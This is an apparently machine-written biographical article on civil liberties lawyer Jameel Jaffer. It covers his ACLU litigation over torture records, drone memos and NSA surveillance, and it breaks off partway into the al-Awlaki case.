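# Jameel Jaffer's Career: From ACLU National Security Lawyer to Director of the Knight First Amendment Institute

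## How did Jaffer become a civil liberties lawyer?

Jameel Jaffer is a Canadian and American civil liberties lawyer and the executive director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, an organisation at Columbia University in New York that brings lawsuits and publishes research on free speech and press freedom. Columbia and the Knight Foundation, a charity that funds journalism, set up the institute in 2016, and Jaffer has run it from the start. As its director, he received the Hillman Foundation's *2026 George Barrett Award for Public Interest Law*. He is also an adjunct professor of law and journalism at Columbia, according to Columbia Law School's *Jameel Jaffer*. Before joining the institute, he spent fourteen years at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where he challenged the US government over torture, surveillance and the deliberate killing of terrorism suspects.

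By his own account, Jaffer drifted into civil liberties law. In *National Security and Civil Liberties*, a 2021 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, he said he had not known from the beginning that he wanted to work at the ACLU, "or even be a lawyer".

### Education and clerkships

Jaffer studied English and mathematics at Williams College in Massachusetts and graduated in 1994. According to a *Toronto Star* column that Common Dreams (2008) republished, he trained as an investment banker in Manhattan, then quit and went to Cambridge. He had his Cambridge master's degree by 1996, so he can't have spent much more than a year in banking, but it left him with savings that mattered later.

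At Cambridge, Jaffer studied development economics, the study of how poor countries grow richer. His degree was a Master of Philosophy, a name Cambridge uses for the degree whatever the subject. The Trudeau Foundation's *Jameel Jaffer* calls it a "Masters Degree in Philosophy", which could suggest that he studied philosophy.

He then went to Harvard Law School and graduated in 1999. He told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that he went because he hadn't worked out what he wanted to do, and law school offered three more years to think about it. He became an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*, a student-run scholarly journal, and wrote a little about civil liberties, which were still an academic interest for him.

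That changed when he went to work for judges as a law clerk. A law clerk is a recent graduate whom a judge hires, usually for a year, as a confidential research assistant. Before a hearing, the clerk reads the briefs and the case record, checks the precedents and writes the judge a memorandum assessing each side's arguments. Afterwards, the clerk often drafts part of the opinion, which the judge may rewrite or discard. Only the judge decides the case, but the clerk sees from the inside which arguments persuade a court and which ones a judge quickly dismisses.

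Jaffer clerked for two judges between 1999 and the autumn of 2001. The first was Judge Amalya Kearse of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The second was Beverley McLachlin, who had become Chief Justice of Canada in January 2000. He recalled that both courts happened to hear a lot of civil liberties cases while he was there and that he got to work on some of them, though he didn't name any. He dates his serious interest in civil liberties and human rights to those two years.

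It did not yet change his plans. He had already lined up a job at a big New York law firm, and he started there when his second clerkship ended.

### The law firm and the detention centres

He arrived in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. By day he worked on equity derivatives (contracts whose value depends on share prices), "essentially helping banks make a lot of money". He found the work intellectually challenging and liked his colleagues.

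He also quickly began doing unpaid work for the ACLU. In the days and weeks after the attacks, the government had rounded up hundreds of people and was holding them in detention centres in New York and New Jersey. Most were immigrants from South Asia or the Middle East, and almost all were Muslim. Immigration cases are civil rather than criminal, so the government does not have to provide a lawyer for someone who cannot pay for one. Jaffer worked with the ACLU to get into the centres and put the men in touch with lawyers who could file habeas petitions, which ask a judge to make the jailer justify holding a prisoner.

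His memory of the scale fits the official record. In 2003, the Justice Department's inspector general reported on 762 people whom the government had held on immigration charges in connection with the investigation of the attacks. The report looked closely at conditions in a federal detention centre in Brooklyn and a county jail in Paterson, New Jersey. The interview is the only evidence for Jaffer's own part in the work. His official biographies don't mention that he worked at a law firm. The ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Jameel Jaffer* lists only the two clerkships before he joined the staff, and the Trudeau Foundation's biography goes straight from McLachlin's chambers to the ACLU.

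The ACLU, where he was volunteering, is a private organisation funded by donations and membership dues. It does not charge the people it represents, and it chooses cases more for the principle at stake than for the client. It sometimes sues in its own name. The 2008 *Toronto Star* column put its membership at about 600,000.

It dates from 1920, and its leaders in 2001 had reason to think about its origins. Anthony Romero, who had become executive director a week before the attacks, told The Fader (2017) that the ACLU grew out of a very similar crisis. A series of bombings, one of them at the home of Attorney General Mitchell Palmer, had led to raids on some 6,000 people, with searches without warrants, detention without due process and immigrants as a particular target. (Romero put the bombings in 1917, "right after World War I". They came in 1919, and the raids followed that winter.)

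Jaffer left the law firm for the ACLU in 2002. He has said he thought his skills were more useful in the detention centres than on derivatives, and that he was making a bigger difference to the people there. Twenty years later, he also recalled feeling that somebody else would be doing his work at the firm the day after he quit, but that nobody was waiting to take over his volunteer work in the detention centres.

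Jaffer said he could afford to take a job at the ACLU. He had left law school without much debt, partly because his parents had helped with the cost and he had worked beforehand, so he did not feel the pressure that keeps many graduates on Wall Street until they have paid off their loans. He called himself lucky to be in that position and to have been offered the job.

### Fourteen years of posts at the ACLU

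Jaffer joined the ACLU as a staff lawyer when its national security work was still improvised. The ACLU says its National Security Project began as an informal working group after the September 2001 attacks. In 2003 he and his colleagues asked the government for its records on the treatment of prisoners, which led to the most productive lawsuit of his career. According to PEN America's *Jameel Jaffer*, from 2004 he also served as a human rights monitor at the military commissions at Guantánamo Bay, the tribunals that the government had set up to try prisoners there. He later gave an interview for the Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *Rule of Law Interviews*, which also include interviews with Morris Davis, once the chief prosecutor at those commissions, and Moazzam Begg, a former Guantánamo prisoner.

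Sources differ on the date of his first promotion. HuffPost and PEN America both say he directed the National Security Project from 2007 to 2010. The Nation's *Jameel Jaffer* (2013), a contributor's page that has since been updated, lists the dates as 2006 to 2016.

The ACLU's documents favour the first version, though they don't settle when he started. The ACLU gave his title as director of the project in its response to a November 2007 appeals court ruling on warrantless wiretapping, and the ACLU (2008) used the same title the following July. He still had that title in an ACLU press release of 16 March 2010, carried by Common Dreams (2010). So he was in the post by late 2007 and stayed until at least March 2010. The later end date in *The Nation* is probably a matter of wording, since he continued to oversee the project in his next job until he left the ACLU. The 2006 start date is harder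 to explain, and 2007 has better support.

In 2010 Jaffer became director of the ACLU's Center for Democracy, while also serving as deputy legal director. The Center brought together the ACLU's work on national security, human rights, free speech, and privacy and technology, so he now managed the National Security Project as one part of a larger portfolio. He still headed the Center in August 2016, when NPR interviewed him about his departure for Columbia (*Outgoing ACLU Director Reviews Tenure Fighting National Security Battles*, Delaware Public Media, 2016).

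As a staff lawyer, Jaffer worked on particular cases. From 2007 he was also responsible for cases that colleagues ran day to day, and after 2010 for whole fields in which other people did most of the arguing. "Jaffer's case" can therefore mean that he argued it in court, that he led or co-led the team, or only that he supervised the lawyers who did.

### How a FOIA case runs

Much of what Jaffer achieved at the ACLU came through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. People who sue the government over torture or wiretapping must first show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard when the programme is secret, whereas FOIA plaintiffs need only to have requested records and not received them. However, they can win nothing more than the records, because the judge rules on whether the agency may withhold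 them and does not decide whether the conduct they describe was legal.

A case starts with a letter to an agency describing the records. The agency then has twenty working days to say whether it will comply, and it can give itself ten more in unusual circumstances. Agencies routinely miss these deadlines for large requests about national security. If the agency refuses, the requester has to appeal within the agency before going to court. If it misses the deadline, the requester can sue immediately.

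The agency can withhold records under nine exemptions, three of which come up often in national security cases. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the CIA relies on one that protects intelligence sources and methods. Exemption 5 covers privileged communications inside the government, including legal advice and deliberations before a decision.

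An agency can also refuse to say whether any records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in the 1970s in a secret attempt to raise a Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this response when the ACLU requested records about drone strikes. The ACLU reported in a March 2010 press release that the Defense, State and Justice Departments had responded to the same request with no documents and no explanation, so it sued all three. It left the CIA out of the lawsuit because the CIA had answered the request, which meant the ACLU had to take the matter to the CIA's Agency Release Panel first.

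In court, the agency must justify what it withholds, and the judge is supposed to consider the question afresh. These cases rarely go to trial. The agency files sworn statements from officials and usually an index that lists each document and the exemption claimed for it. The requester argues that these are too vague or inconsistent with what officials have already said in public. The judge can read the disputed documents in private and order the agency to release them with the exempt passages blacked out. In practice, judges give a lot of weight to an official's sworn prediction that disclosure would harm national security, which is the main reason such cases are hard to win and one reason they can last for years.

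A requester may sue in its home district or in Washington. The ACLU is headquartered in New York, so appeals from its home district go to the Second Circuit, where Jaffer had clerked.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

Some of the documents he wanted most came from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. The White House or an agency can ask the OLC whether an action would be lawful, and the executive branch treats the written answer as binding unless the president or the attorney general overrules it or the office withdraws it. A court can disagree, but only if somebody manages to bring a case. In the meantime, an official who followed the opinion has a strong defence against prosecution.

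An OLC opinion can thus work much like a court's ruling, except that only one side has been heard and the public may never learn that the question came up. Jaffer later wrote an essay about the office, "Judging in Secret", for *The New York Review of Books*. The office's best-known opinion, issued in August 2002, concerned the interrogation of prisoners. Under it, physical pain amounted to torture only if it was of the kind that accompanies organ failure or death. The opinion became public nearly two years later, in 2004.

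When a requester asks for such an opinion under FOIA, the government typically replies that it is classified, that it is confidential legal advice, or both. Requesters usually answer the claim of confidential advice by arguing that an agency has adopted the opinion as a rule it follows. Courts call such rules "working law", and Exemption 5 does not protect them. The two sides can argue for a long time about whether an opinion has become working law, particularly when only the government has read it.

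## How did he get secret records on torture and drone killing released?

In the spring of 2003, Jaffer and Amrit Singh, another lawyer who had recently joined the ACLU, noticed a few news reports about Americans abusing prisoners overseas. They wondered whether the incidents formed a pattern and whether a FOIA request could uncover it. Colleagues who knew FOIA better were sceptical. One jokingly offered a dollar for every page they turned up, and another asked Singh whether she was clearing shelf space. By 2009 they had turned up 130,000 pages, according to a *New York Times* profile of the two lawyers excerpted in History News Network's *A.C.L.U. Lawyers Mine Torture Documents for Truth*.

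### The request and the lawsuit

The ACLU sent the request on 7 October 2003, together with the Center for Constitutional Rights, Physicians for Human Rights and two veterans' groups. It went to the CIA and the Departments of Defense, State, Justice and Homeland Security. The groups wanted records on the treatment of prisoners held abroad, on deaths in custody, and on rendition, the practice of handing prisoners over to countries known to use torture.

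The Pentagon refused to expedite the request. It argued that the subject did not raise questions about the government's integrity that affected public confidence, according to the ACLU's *U.S. Illegally Withheld Records on Abuses at Abu Ghraib and Elsewhere* (2004). After almost eight months, the agencies had released only one record, a set of State Department talking points for dealing with the media.

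In April 2004, CBS and *The New Yorker* published leaked photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, which made the Pentagon's position much harder to defend. The groups sent a second request in May and sued on 2 June 2004 in the federal court in Manhattan.

Several accounts get that date wrong. Jaffer told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that the lawsuit dated from 2003, as did Hendler (2009) in *Transparency Interview*, a conversation with Singh for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Both seem to have confused the request with the suit. An appeals court later gave the date as 2 July 2004. The correct date is 2 June 2004, when the complaint was entered as the first item on the docket, as cited by Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2011) in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Hold Defendant Central Intelligence Agency*.

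Jaffer and Singh came up with the idea for the request, but they had a lot of help with the lawsuit. The ACLU's announcement named Lawrence Lustberg and Jennifer Ching, of a New Jersey law firm, as the lawyers handling the case, and listed Jaffer and Singh among the other attorneys. Singh argued the best-known part of the case, over photographs of abuse, in both the trial court and the appeals court.

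Hellerstein, the trial judge, gave the plaintiffs their first important win on 15 September 2004. He criticised the agencies' "glacial pace" and gave them a month to produce the records or identify what they were withholding. The government had objected on national security grounds. Hellerstein answered that nobody could judge whether a document was exempt until an agency had found and listed it, and that an agency could list its most sensitive records privately for the court.

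The CIA resisted for longer. A statute exempts the agency's operational files from FOIA searches, but the exemption does not cover material that bears on an internal investigation of wrongdoing. The agency's inspector general was already investigating abuses in Iraq. In February 2005, Hellerstein ruled that the CIA had to search the documents the inspector general had collected and could not wait for the investigation to end.

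### What the government released

The ACLU began receiving many more documents after the September order. In December 2004 it published emails in which FBI agents at Guantánamo described interrogators leaving prisoners chained to the floor for a day at a time. In March 2005 it published a September 2003 directive in which Ricardo Sanchez, the American commander in Iraq, allowed interrogators to use dogs and stress positions. That October it published autopsy and death reports on 44 prisoners. The military had classed 21 of the deaths as homicides.

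These records mattered because the Bush administration had blamed Abu Ghraib on a few soldiers. The FBI emails concerned a prison on another continent, and the Sanchez directive showed that a general had approved harsh methods in writing.

The military released far more documents than the CIA. By the ACLU's count in 2009, the Defense Department had released 2,814, the State Department 998, the FBI 872, the rest of the Justice Department 145 and the CIA 49, about one per cent of the total. The page total overstates how much was disclosed, since many of the classified pages were largely blacked out. The ACLU now claims only "more than 100,000 pages".

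The four torture memos, about 120 pages in all, came out on 16 April 2009. One was from August 2002, and Steven Bradbury, then head of the OLC, had signed the other three in May 2005. The 2002 memo, a companion to the opinion on organ failure that had leaked in 2004, approved specific methods, including waterboarding and shutting a prisoner in a small box. In an ACLU statement two weeks earlier, a day before a court deadline, Jaffer had accused the Bush administration of using national security as a pretext for hiding the Bradbury memos and urged the new president, Barack Obama, to release them.

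On 24 August 2009, the government released a fuller version of the CIA inspector general's 109-page 2004 report on the interrogation programme. The version it had released in May 2008 was almost completely blacked out, and Hellerstein had upheld most of the deletions. Singh told Hendler that the government released the fuller version because the Justice Department had decided to stop claiming the exemptions, not because a court had ordered it.

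The same was true of the OLC memos. The lawsuit had forced the government to identify the documents and repeatedly face deadlines, but only the new administration released secrets that the old one had mostly managed to protect in court.

### The photographs

The ACLU had less success with the photographs. It won in court for years but did not get most of them. The fight began with the Abu Ghraib pictures that a soldier, Joseph Darby, had given to Army investigators. The government first objected that publishing them would invade the prisoners' privacy, and the ACLU replied that faces and other identifying features could be blacked out.

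More than two months after the judge heard arguments, the government added a second objection, citing FOIA's exemption for law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual". General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in a sworn statement that insurgents would use the pictures to recruit and to incite violence against American troops and Iraqi civilians.

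In reply, the ACLU offered testimony from Khaled Fahmy, a historian of the Middle East at New York University. He said that Muslims would react to the pictures much as anyone else would, and that many would respect a country that was open about its misconduct. The ACLU also argued that Congress had written the exemption for people caught up in investigations, such as witnesses and informants, and that the government had a separate power to classify any picture it thought too dangerous to publish.

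In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Defense*, Hellerstein (2005) ordered the release of most of the pictures with identities hidden. "Our nation does not surrender to blackmail", he wrote. He didn't deny the risk but thought the pictures' public value outweighed it, because a photograph was better evidence of what had happened than any summary.

The government appealed, then dropped the appeal when many of the pictures appeared on the internet in March 2006. It turned out to be holding 29 more, from at least seven places in Iraq and Afghanistan. Hellerstein ordered the release of 21 of them, and in September 2008 the Second Circuit agreed. Gleeson (2008) wrote the opinion, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Defense*. He assumed for the sake of argument that the pictures could provoke violence, but held that "any individual" meant someone the government could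 identify with reasonable specificity, not an unknown member of a population of millions.

Because he left open whether releasing the photographs would be dangerous, the government could raise the danger again elsewhere. The Obama administration promised to release them by 28 May 2009, but Obama changed his mind after Iraq's prime minister warned that they would fuel an insurrection. That autumn, Congress passed a law that let the defence secretary withhold pictures taken of prisoners between September 2001 and January 2009 if he certified that releasing them would endanger Americans. Each certificate lasts three years, and he can renew it without limit. Robert Gates signed the first on 13 November, and the Supreme Court set aside the ruling in the ACLU's favour later that month.

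In a statement that the ACLU (2009) issued that day, Jaffer objected that it was dangerous to let a government hide misconduct because someone somewhere "might react badly – or even violently". Under the government's argument, the worse the abuse, the stronger the case for hiding it. Still, the government had described a real problem. In a law review article, Schindler pointed out that some material is inflammatory without being secret in the usual sense, and that American law had never properly provided for it.

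The case went on for nine more years. Hellerstein accepted the Gates certificate in 2011. In 2014 he rejected the almost identical one that replaced it, partly because American combat troops had left Iraq. He also wanted proof that the secretary had considered each picture individually. In 2015 a new secretary, Ashton Carter, cleared 198 pictures and certified the rest. The Pentagon published the 198 in early 2016; they showed prisoners' wounds, according to Courthouse News.

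Hellerstein ordered the release of the remainder in 2017, and the government appealed again. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Defense* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ended the dispute in the government's favour. It held that Carter's decision was "logical and plausible" because lawyers and officers had reviewed every picture and four senior commanders had warned of the danger. Jaffer had left the ACLU by then, and his former colleague Dror Ladin argued the case.

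### The destroyed tapes

Some of the evidence no longer existed, including 92 videotapes of the CIA's 2002 interrogations of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The CIA's inspector general had watched the tapes in May 2003 and counted 83 applications of the waterboard. He also found that interrogators used far more water than the OLC had approved, and one of them explained that the CIA's version was different because it was "for real".

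CIA officials destroyed the tapes in November 2005, more than a year after Hellerstein's first order to produce or identify such records. They had never told him the tapes existed. After the destruction became public in December 2007, the ACLU and its New York affiliate, the NYCLU, asked him to hold the agency in contempt. The NYCLU knew of only two tapes then. The CIA admitted to all 92 in March 2009.

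In its defence, the agency said that the tapes had remained exempt from any FOIA search because the inspector general had looked at them during a "special review", not an "investigation". It also argued that it could lawfully have withheld the tapes anyway.

Hellerstein refused to hold the CIA in contempt, at a hearing in August 2011 and in a written opinion that October. According to JURIST's *Federal judge again declines to hold CIA in contempt for destruction of* (2011), he reasoned that civil contempt is meant to secure compliance or repair a wrong, and that only criminal contempt is meant to punish. He thought the CIA had done nearly all it could to make amends by handing over documents about the tapes and adopting new rules on destroying records, but he ordered it to pay the ACLU's legal fees.

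The result was mild for an agency that had destroyed evidence while under a court order, but the motion brought out much about what was on the tapes and how the CIA came to destroy them. The ACLU might not have obtained the tapes even if they had survived, because in May 2012 the Second Circuit let the CIA withhold other waterboarding records and a photograph of Abu Zubaydah.

### The drone records

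Jaffer's role is clearer in the drone cases, because he argued both main appeals. The first arose from the ACLU's January 2010 request about drone strikes, to which the CIA gave a Glomar response. After losing an administrative appeal at the CIA, the ACLU added the agency to its lawsuit in June 2010. A trial judge in Washington upheld the CIA's response in 2011.

A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already officially acknowledged what it is refusing to confirm. A leak or a newspaper story isn't enough. When Jaffer argued the appeal in September 2012, he could cite several public statements by officials. Obama had discussed drone strikes in public, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had defended them in a long speech. Leon Panetta had praised their precision while running the CIA.

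In *ACLU v. CIA*, decided on 15 March 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the ACLU. Judge Merrick Garland wrote that, after such statements, it was neither logical nor plausible for the CIA to deny having even an intelligence interest in drone strikes. He did not decide whether the agency carried them out. The ruling required the CIA only to admit that it had records and justify withholding them, not to release any. The agency did so, and the courts let it withhold nearly all of them.

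The second appeal produced the memo on killing a US citizen. *The New York Times* was as important to this case as the ACLU. Two of its reporters, Scott Shane and Charlie Savage, had asked for OLC opinions on targeted killing, and the paper sued in December 2011. The ACLU filed a broader suit in February 2012. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against both in January 2013, but she likened her position to something out of *Alice in Wonderland* because she could find no way to stop the executive branch from declaring its conduct lawful while keeping its reasons secret.

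A month later, a Justice Department white paper on killing citizens leaked to NBC News, and the department then officially released it. The white paper followed much the same reasoning as the memo. On 21 April 2014 the Second Circuit reversed McMahon in *New York Times v. Department of Justice*. The court held that the government had given up its right to keep the legal analysis secret by publishing the white paper and repeatedly assuring the public that such killings were lawful.

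The court attached the memo to a revised opinion on 23 June 2014. David Barron, then head of the OLC, had signed it in July 2010. It concluded that a federal law against murdering Americans abroad did not apply to a lawful act of war, and that the government could kill Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen, if capturing him was not feasible. The pages setting out the evidence against him stayed blacked out. In 2015 the same court let the government withhold several other OLC documents on drone strikes.

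The last big disclosure of Jaffer's time at the ACLU came in August 2016, when another FOIA suit led to the release of a redacted copy of Obama's 2013 rules for approving strikes away from battlefields. The court noted this in *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. Department of Defense et al*, a later case about drone records.

### The two books

Jaffer turned both sets of records into books. *Administration of Torture*, which he and Singh published with Columbia University Press in 2007, reproduces hundreds of pages from the torture case, including FBI emails, interrogation directives and autopsy reports. In a long introductory essay, they trace the abuse to policies that senior civilian and military officials had adopted, and reject the idea that it was the work of a few soldiers. The book came out before the OLC memos were released in 2009, so it is much stronger on the military than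 on the CIA.

*The Drone Memos* (2016), which Jaffer edited alone, collects the Barron memo, the white papers, the 2013 rules and speeches in which officials defended targeted killing. In his introduction, Jaffer argues that government lawyers stretched the law of war to cover killings far from any battlefield, while secrecy protected their reasoning from challenge. In the documents, officials make the opposing case that the country was at war with al-Qaeda and could treat its leaders as military targets wherever they were.

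In *Drone Memos*, a 2016 podcast for the Council on Foreign Relations, Micah Zenko recommended both books and called the first "excellent". He was a sympathetic reader because he had also criticised the secrecy of the drone programme.

According to an ACLU biography, Jaffer began another book, on privacy and secrecy, in 2013. It isn't clear what became of it. He may have used some of the work in *The Drone Memos*, which has "secrecy" in its subtitle.

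### Did disclosure change policy?

Jaffer told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that it is hard to trace a policy to any one cause, but that the documents from the torture case made "a very big difference" to interrogation policy over time. He gave three examples: Congress restricted interrogation methods, the Bush administration closed the CIA's secret prisons, and Obama rescinded the memos that had authorised torture.

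The first example is the best supported. In December 2005, Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment and limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. The FBI emails and the Sanchez directive had been public for months by then, but so had the Abu Ghraib photographs, which reached far more people. That September, Army captain Ian Fishback had also written to Senator John McCain, who sponsored the ban, about soldiers beating prisoners in Iraq.

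The secret prisons are a weaker example. *The Washington Post* revealed them in November 2005, from its own sources. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the Geneva Conventions' ban on cruel treatment covered al-Qaeda prisoners, which exposed CIA interrogators to prosecution. Bush emptied the prisons that September but kept the programme, and the CIA held at least two more men before he left office. Obama later ordered the prisons closed.

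The release of the OLC memos, which Jaffer had sought, can't have caused Obama's decision to stop relying on them. Obama told officials to stop on 22 January 2009, two days after he took office, and the memos came out nearly three months later. Earlier releases may have helped make torture an issue in the 2008 election, but Obama's opponent, John McCain, also opposed torture.

Jaffer has given other people much of the credit. In an interview with German (2014) in *Rethinking Intelligence*, he said that whistleblowers had driven many of the national security debates since 2001, and he praised the soldiers and officials who had risked their careers to oppose torture from the inside. He also called it a scandal that the senior officials responsible for torture had never been held accountable. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into CIA interrogations the day the inspector general's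 report came out and closed it three years later without charging anyone.

The lawsuit probably did more to establish what had happened than to stop it. Leaks had started the debate, but a leak usually gives the public one document or a few pictures, which officials can call unrepresentative. It was much harder for them to say that about thousands of the government's own records from several agencies.

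The drone records led to less change. Jaffer said in 2021 that he and his colleagues had failed to persuade the Obama administration to give courts a larger role in overseeing targeted killing, and that Donald Trump then expanded the programme. The rules the ACLU obtained in August 2016 were only presidential policy, and Trump replaced them with looser ones in 2017.

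## What happened when he challenged surveillance and targeted killing in court?

FOIA suits could reveal what the government had done, but to get a ruling on whether it was legal, Jaffer and his colleagues had to sue over the conduct itself. They mostly lost, usually before the judge reached that question. In his 2014 interview with German, Jaffer said the two sides had filed thousands of briefs about national security policy since 2001, yet "virtually every case has been litigated over a threshold issue".

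Four threshold doctrines come up repeatedly in Jaffer's cases. Under each, a court can dismiss a case without deciding whether the challenged conduct was lawful. Standing requires plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a case, or end the case altogether, if a trial would expose information that could harm national security. The political question doctrine keeps judges out of decisions that the Constitution gives to Congress or the president. Official immunity generally protects individual officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that the courts had already clearly established.

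### National security letters

Jaffer's early surveillance cases avoided the standing problem because his clients already had the proof they needed. A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records, made without a judge's approval and usually with an order to keep it secret. In early 2004 the FBI sent one to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. The ACLU sued for him that April in *Doe v. Ashcroft*. Because of the secrecy order, Merrill could not use his name, and the ACLU could not announce the lawsuit for several weeks. Jaffer worked on the case with Ann Beeson, a more senior colleague.

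The government argued that the FBI needed such records early in an investigation and that publicity would warn suspects. In September 2004 Judge Victor Marrero struck the law down because it gave recipients no real way to go to court and permanently barred them from talking about the letters. A year later, a judge in Connecticut ruled for a group of librarians who had received a similar letter. Congress then amended the law to let recipients challenge the letters, but it told judges to accept the FBI's claim that secrecy was necessary unless the FBI had acted in bad faith.

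Marrero struck down the amended law in 2007. Jaffer argued the government's appeal, *Doe v. Mukasey*, and in December 2008 the Second Circuit mostly agreed with him about the secrecy orders. It held that if a recipient objected, the government had to go to court and give a good reason for the order. The FBI kept its power to demand the records. Merrill could not identify himself until 2010 or describe everything the FBI had asked for until 2015.

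### Proving secret surveillance

People who only suspected that the government was listening to them had a much harder time. In January 2006 the ACLU sued over the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping on behalf of journalists, scholars and lawyers who often called people abroad. Beeson argued the case, and Jaffer was on the team. They won in Detroit that August, but an appeals court threw the case out in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their own calls. The state secrets privilege prevented them from finding out whether it had.

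The privilege could also block lawsuits by people who knew they had been injured. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for helping the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. Ben Wizner argued the case for the ACLU while Jaffer oversaw its national security work. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the case because it thought even a trial based on public evidence would risk exposing secrets.

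The FISA Amendments Act became law in July 2008. It let the government collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approves the general procedures. The ACLU sued the day the act became law, representing Amnesty International and others, and argued that it allowed unconstitutional searches of Americans who spoke to those foreigners. The government replied that the plaintiffs could not show it would intercept their communications. A trial judge agreed, but the Second Circuit let the suit go ahead.

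Jaffer argued the case in the Supreme Court on 29 October 2012, against Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, according to the docket in Certpool's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. He lost 5–4 on 26 February 2013. Writing for the majority in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), Justice Samuel Alito held that a future injury must be "certainly impending". He listed five things that would have to happen first: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts, and catch them while they were talking to the plaintiffs.

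Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to speak to people in person. Alito answered that they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money because of a fear they couldn't substantiate.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought common sense was enough to show that the government would likely intercept the plaintiffs' communications. The plaintiffs included a lawyer for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was accused of planning the September 11 attacks, and a researcher who traced people the CIA had handed over for torture. Breyer reasoned that the government had both the motive and the means to listen to their conversations. Under the older law, it had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails of another of the lawyer's clients. Breyer added that the government rarely asked the surveillance court for something the law did not allow.

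The plaintiffs had warned that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. Alito answered partly that the government had to notify any criminal defendant against whom it used the surveillance, and the defendant could then challenge the law. Verrilli had told the Court the same thing. But prosecutors had not been giving such notice. After Verrilli discovered this and objected, the Justice Department changed its practice, and in October 2013 it notified a defendant for the first time.

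Jaffer described this to German as a "shell game" in which the government told each court that another one was handling the matter. He said it had protected the law from review for six years, though it was actually a little over five. The government's misstatement was serious, but the truth might not have changed the result, because Alito had also written that the plaintiffs would not gain standing even if no one else could sue.

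### The call-records programme

Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), supplied the missing proof. On 5 June 2013, *The Guardian* published a secret order from his files that required Verizon to give the NSA its customers' calling records in bulk. The ACLU, a Verizon customer, sued on 11 June, according to its page about the case.

The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. It argued that everyone's call records were relevant because investigators might find a suspect's contacts among them. A trial judge accepted this argument in December 2013. Jaffer helped lead the ACLU's team, but his colleague Alex Abdo argued the appeal.

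On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled for the ACLU in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Judge Gerard Lynch had also written the Second Circuit's decision in the Amnesty case, which the Supreme Court reversed. He distinguished that reversal by writing that these plaintiffs "need not speculate" about whether the government had their records, a line highlighted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015). He called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted", as The Intercept (2015) reported. He did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, because it went beyond what Congress had allowed.

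Jaffer's Knight Institute biography overstates the lawsuit's effect by saying that he co-led the team that "forced" the NSA to abandon the programme. The Second Circuit did not order the agency to stop, since section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, as the law firm ZwillGen noted. Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act, which became law on 2 June and gave the NSA six months to wind the programme down. The court refused the ACLU's request to stop the collection during those months.

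President Obama had also said in early 2014 that he wanted the government to stop holding the records. Still, the ruling was well timed, because Senate leaders were trying to renew section 215 unchanged and the court had just ruled that its existing wording did not authorise the programme. The House passed the reform bill six days later. Jaffer had also pressed for reform at a Senate hearing in July 2013. He told German that none of the reforms under discussion would have been possible without Snowden.

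The biography also credits him with "a major part" in the ACLU's decision to represent Snowden, whom the Justice Department had charged under the Espionage Act, but it gives no details. The claim is plausible because Jaffer directed the Center for Democracy, where Wizner, who became Snowden's main lawyer at the ACLU, ran a project. Wizner has done the public work of representing Snowden.

### The al-Awlaki cases

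Anwar al-Awlaki, a Muslim cleric born in New Mexico, had moved to Yemen and joined al-Qaeda's branch there. In early 2010 newspapers reported that the military and the CIA had put him on lists of people to kill. His father, Nasser, a former Yemeni agriculture minister, wanted a court to prevent the killing. Jaffer and his colleagues took the case with the Center for Constitutional Rights (CCR), another legal charity in New York.

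They first needed a licence to act as lawyers, because the Treasury had listed al-Awlaki as a terrorist that July, which made it a crime to provide legal services on his behalf without one. The two groups sued over the rule in August, as JURIST's *Rights groups challenge US regulation restricting legal assistance for terror suspects* (2010) reported, and the Treasury quickly granted them a licence.

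They filed the main suit on 30 August 2010. Nasser al-Awlaki did not deny his son's links to al-Qaeda. He asked for an order forbidding the government to kill his son away from a battlefield unless his son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat" and only lethal force would stop him. He also asked the government to disclose its standard for putting citizens on such lists.

The government would not confirm that it planned to kill al-Awlaki. It argued that his father had no standing to sue on his behalf because al-Awlaki could surrender safely, and that judges were not equipped to weigh military threats as they arose. It also invoked the state secrets privilege, but asked the judge to consider that privilege only if the other arguments failed.

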